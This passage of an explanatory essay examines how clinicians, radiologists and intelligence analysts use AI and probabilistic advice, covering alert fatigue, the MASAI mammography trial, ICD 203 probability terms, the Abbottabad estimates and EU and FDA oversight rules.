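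The evidence for these ingredients is indirect. In the trivia matches, explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% higher rate of abandoning wrong answers. Players also trusted explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherence and understanding of the question were better guides to whether the AI was right. Mishra and colleagues also point to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which inconsistencies within an AI's explanation reduced reliance particularly on its wrong answers. Readers can spot a contradiction in an explanation without knowing the right answer, but they have no reasoning to check when they are shown only that two models disagree.

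## Systems in use and the rules on what they must show

### Alerts that clinicians override

Much of the decision support in clinics and hospitals is simpler than the displays in the experiments. The software shows a warning only when it detects a problem, such as two drugs that interact, and the clinician can accept or dismiss the warning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier research in which clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these dismissals were justified, but some led clinicians to miss important information.

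The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. Ancker and colleagues compared two possible causes. Clinicians may get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The researchers analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. These clinicians had received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

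The results favoured the first cause. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. Clinicians who got more repeat reminders about the same patient were also less likely to accept them. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time.

A drop of 30% per reminder is steep enough for extra reminders to defeat their purpose. Suppose clinicians who get one reminder per visit accept 30% of them:

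| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 21% | 42 |
| 3 | 15% | 44 |
| 4 | 10% | 41 |
| 5 | 7% | 36 |

After the third reminder, each additional one reduces the total number accepted. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders. The calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, which a comparison between clinicians cannot prove. Ancker and colleagues also mention an earlier review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

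Newer studies mostly have similar findings, but they don't provide an updated overall override rate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British hospitals, based partly on nurses' own reports, in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose.

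Each warning may be reasonable on its own and still reduce the attention clinicians give to the others. An experiment on a single display can easily miss this effect. A hospital that adds a confidence warning to its lung-scan software therefore also has to consider how many warnings its doctors already see.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Three departments used AI tools, and in all three the radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result.

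| Department | What the AI showed | What radiologists could check it against | How they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles around possible nodules | A detailed CT scan with adjustable views, and earlier scans | Often changed their opinion |
| Breast (cancer) | Shapes marking suspicious areas | Mammograms, earlier images and patient records | Usually dismissed it |
| Children's (bone age) | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Rarely changed their opinion |

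None of the tools explained its results, and in all three departments the AI's results differed from the radiologists' judgments in most cases. The chest radiologists responded by examining each area the AI had marked, then accepting or rejecting the mark. Radiologists in the other two departments kept opening the AI's results but seldom let them affect the diagnosis.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. The AI mostly marked areas they had already judged normal, and they dismissed these marks as false alarms. When an area worried them but the AI did not mark it, they did not feel able to cancel a biopsy because the mark was missing. The AI's output could therefore hardly change a decision in either direction.

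In the children's department, part of the problem was that radiologists estimated bone age in whole years, because their textbook had one standard image per year, while the AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". The radiologists could not tell how much a difference of several months mattered. In published tests, the tool matched radiologists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time, so many of the disagreements about exact age may have been too small to affect the conclusion. A confidence envelope, such as 11 to 12.5 years, could have shown the radiologists whether their estimate was compatible with the AI's. The hospital's tool did not provide one, so the study could not test whether it would have helped.

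Lebovitz and colleagues lacked data on long-term health outcomes, so they could not tell whether ignoring the AI harmed patients. Their study shows that professionals can use a tool in every case without considering its advice. A hospital would not discover this by counting how often they open the tool.

Some newer products show a suspicion score as well as a location. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, includes a mammogram on which the software has outlined a cancer and given it such a score. The score is a single number without an uncertainty range, and it is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

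### Letting a score decide who reads the scan

A hospital can use such a score without asking radiologists to interpret it. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether an AI score could decide which ones need both. It randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to standard double reading or to a procedure described by AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*:

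1. The software gives each woman's mammograms a score from 1 to 10 for cancer risk.
2. If the score is 1 to 9, one radiologist reads them.
3. If the score is 10, two radiologists read them.

About 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With two readings for the rest, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% that the trial reported.

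The reduction did not lead to more missed cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a significant difference, with no significant increase in false positives. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading. The 12% reduction in the interval cancer rate was not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

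With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates mean roughly 74 more cancers were found at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation because most of the extra cancers were invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would make this clearer.

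When software sorts cases instead of advising on each one, a fixed rule acts on the score, so nobody has to decide whether to trust a 7. The scores only have to place enough of the cancers above the cut-off. Errors also have different consequences. If the software gives a cancer a score of 4, the woman loses the second reading, but one radiologist still examines her mammograms. Wrong advice can change the radiologist's judgment, as it changed clinicians' decisions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

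However, sorting alone cannot easily explain why MASAI found more cancers, because no woman in the AI group had more readings than the women in the comparison group, and most had fewer. The increase probably came from a change in how radiologists read the images. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the software also highlighted suspicious areas, so the trial tested advice as well as sorting. Radiologists may also have looked harder at images they knew had high scores, or had more time for each image. The trial shows the effect of the whole procedure but not how much each part contributed.

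Other trials used AI in different roles. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial, the AI was an independent reader, and radiologists made their own assessments without seeing its results. One radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. This resembles the procedure Berger and colleagues examined, in which a person and an AI answer separately. In South Korea's AI-STREAM study, a single radiologist found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, so advice on each case can also help. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* warns against averaging these trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

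A programme that sorts by score also has to recheck its cut-off whenever the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on past examinations. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the women with these cancers would have had only one reading.

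### Fixed words for probability

Intelligence agencies have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since their analysts advise officials who seldom have time to examine the evidence. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 governs how analysts express uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives two sets of terms and the range for each:

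| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" starts at 55% on this scale but at 66% in the IPCC's reports, so a common scale helps only readers who know which one applies. Even a table of definitions helped only slightly in the experiments on verbal probabilities.

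The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They could write, for example: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies on one source." An AI adviser that reports only "80%" does not make this distinction, because the figure could be based on thousands of similar cases or very few.

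Analysts must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies, and they must not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

In practice, separating likelihood from confidence has not worked well. A National Intelligence University research note (2024), written around 2019 and released by ODNI about five years later, found that the rules had never clearly defined "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence. Agencies used different criteria, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. The two concepts also overlap, because weak evidence should affect both. For example, the note calls it nonsensical to judge an invasion "almost certain" with low confidence. Putting the two statements in separate sentences does not remove the contradiction.

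Some analysts may rarely consult the scale. A commentary in The Cipher Brief argues it is too cumbersome for the emails and phone calls in which analysts often give their most useful advice.

### Conflicting estimates about Abbottabad

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports estimates from published accounts of the discussions. The CIA officer who led the search put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director for intelligence put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some said 40% or even 30%.

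Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and described the figures as "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". After the raid, he told an interviewer that "this was still a 55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). In other accounts, he called it 50–50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker who found the estimates equally credible should have acted on their average. Suppose one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%. If you pick an urn at random and draw a marble, the chance of red is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. In the same way, equally credible estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% combine to give 69%, well above even odds.

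More credible estimates should get more weight. If an 80% estimate is twice as credible as a 40% one, their weighted average is (2 × 80% + 40%) / 3, or about 67%. In the Abbottabad case, Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given less weight to the lowest figure because it came from a team told to challenge the evidence. They also think analysts should do this weighting, since a president knows less about the people who made the estimates.

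Averaging assumes that everyone has the same evidence. In another of their examples, two analysts both put the chance that one country will attack another at 5%. One then learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher figure than either analyst. If the two clues are independent signs of an attack, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. Averaging has the same problem when AI models have different inputs, such as when one reads a scan and another reads blood tests.

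Friedman and Zeckhauser argue more broadly that a range of probabilities is equivalent to a single number when choosing between actions now. They think caution should affect how the decision-maker values the outcomes, not the probability. Roussos and colleagues, writing about insurance, take a different view: the more important a decision is, the wider the range of models it has to hold up across.

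A range can still matter if the decision-maker can wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore propose that analysts add a statement of "responsiveness", meaning how far new information could move the estimate within a given time. They give three situations with the same starting estimate of 70%. The last column below assumes that a raid is worthwhile if the chance is above 45%.

| Prospect for new information | Possible estimates after a month | Chance that waiting stops the raid |
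|---|---|---|
| None expected | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0% |
| Small shifts | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | 5% |
| Possible proof | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50%) or 0% (15%) | 15% |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70%, because an analyst who expected the estimate to rise should already have raised it. But waiting is worth much more in the third situation than in the first. Decision-makers have to weigh that value against the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave. A doctor deciding whether to order another scan also needs to know how much the estimate could change, and neither a confidence score nor a vote between models provides this.

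The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects the claim that Obama put the odds at 50–50. Kay thinks Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was there, but one outcome cannot show which estimate was best. It also cannot show that better presentation would have changed the decision, since Obama ordered the raid even though he described the odds as close to even.

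### What the law requires a system to tell its user

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, lending and law enforcement. Under Article 13, the company that provides such a system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which using it may create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how it performs for specific persons or groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues hope to meet this last requirement by measuring disagreement between models.

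Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

Neither article applies to these systems yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, which can include medical devices.

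In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four criteria in a 2016 law. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth criterion is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The lung-scan adviser would therefore still be regulated as a device, no matter how well its recommendations were explained.

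The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026). The FDA did not seek public comment on the changes, and the guidance does not specifically mention AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

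Neither the two EU articles nor the FDA's fourth criterion specifies a confidence score for each case, a prediction set, a notice of disagreement or a way to abstain. They mostly concern general information, explanations and the user's freedom to decide. The experiments give only modest support for relying on the first two:

| What the rules call for | Closest experimental result |
|---|---|
| The system's overall accuracy (AI Act) | Stating it barely changed people's accuracy in Behzad and colleagues' income experiment |
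| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | Telling people that an AI was overconfident restored almost none of the lost benefit in the city-photograph experiment |
| The basis for a recommendation (FDA) | Explanations in the car-price experiment led people to follow more right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice |

These studies are imperfect tests of the rules because most of the participants were lay people, whereas the FDA's criterion concerns health professionals who may be able to check a recommendation against a patient's record. A professional may also get more from an explanation than a crowd worker. But Lebovitz and colleagues' study suggests that the chance to review a recommendation is of little use to someone with less than three minutes per patient.

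Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more accurate when they could choose only from the model's list than when they could also choose outside it (the lenient version). Article 14, however, requires that overseers be able to disregard the output. A hospital that used a strict list would therefore have to let doctors override it, which would make it more like the lenient version. The requirement is easier to defend when the doctor has information that the model lacks.

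The FDA's change on single recommendations affects the choice between showing a single answer and showing a prediction set, which researchers have tested. Prediction sets helped people on difficult images but did worse than a single answer on some easy ones, so neither format is always safer. A single recommendation without a score doesn't show the doctor whether the case is difficult or easy.

### What field evidence cannot separate

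The breast and chest departments in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had similar AI displays but used them very differently, which shows that a display does not determine how people use it. The breast radiologists had very little time, their AI marked many areas they considered normal, and their images gave them fewer ways to check its results than a CT scan would. Lebovitz and colleagues name all three as possible causes and leave separating their effects to future research.

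The effect of training is equally hard to isolate. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The nurse practitioners' training may have made them more willing to follow warnings, but they may also have seen different patients or worried more about being blamed if they ignored an alert and something went wrong.

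Liability affects everyone in a department at once, so comparing colleagues reveals little about its effect. One of the chest radiologists explained their caution by saying "you're still responsible". A radiologist who dismisses an AI's mark on what turns out to be cancer may have to justify that decision later, which could encourage unnecessary tests. But ordering a biopsy for every mark would harm many healthy patients. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, published a summary of a proposal to give AI and radiologists separate roles. The summary lists liability together with unclear workflows, poor incentives and cognitive biases as obstacles to AI that assists radiologists.

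A hospital could isolate the effect of the display by varying it at random within one department. For example, the software could show the suspicion score on half of the mammograms and hide it on the rest, with the same radiologists, caseload and legal rules for both. Repeating the comparison in busy and quiet weeks would show whether the effect depends on workload, and repeating it before and after a training course would suggest what the training adds. Studying the effect of liability would still require comparing hospitals or countries with different rules, which also differ in many other ways.
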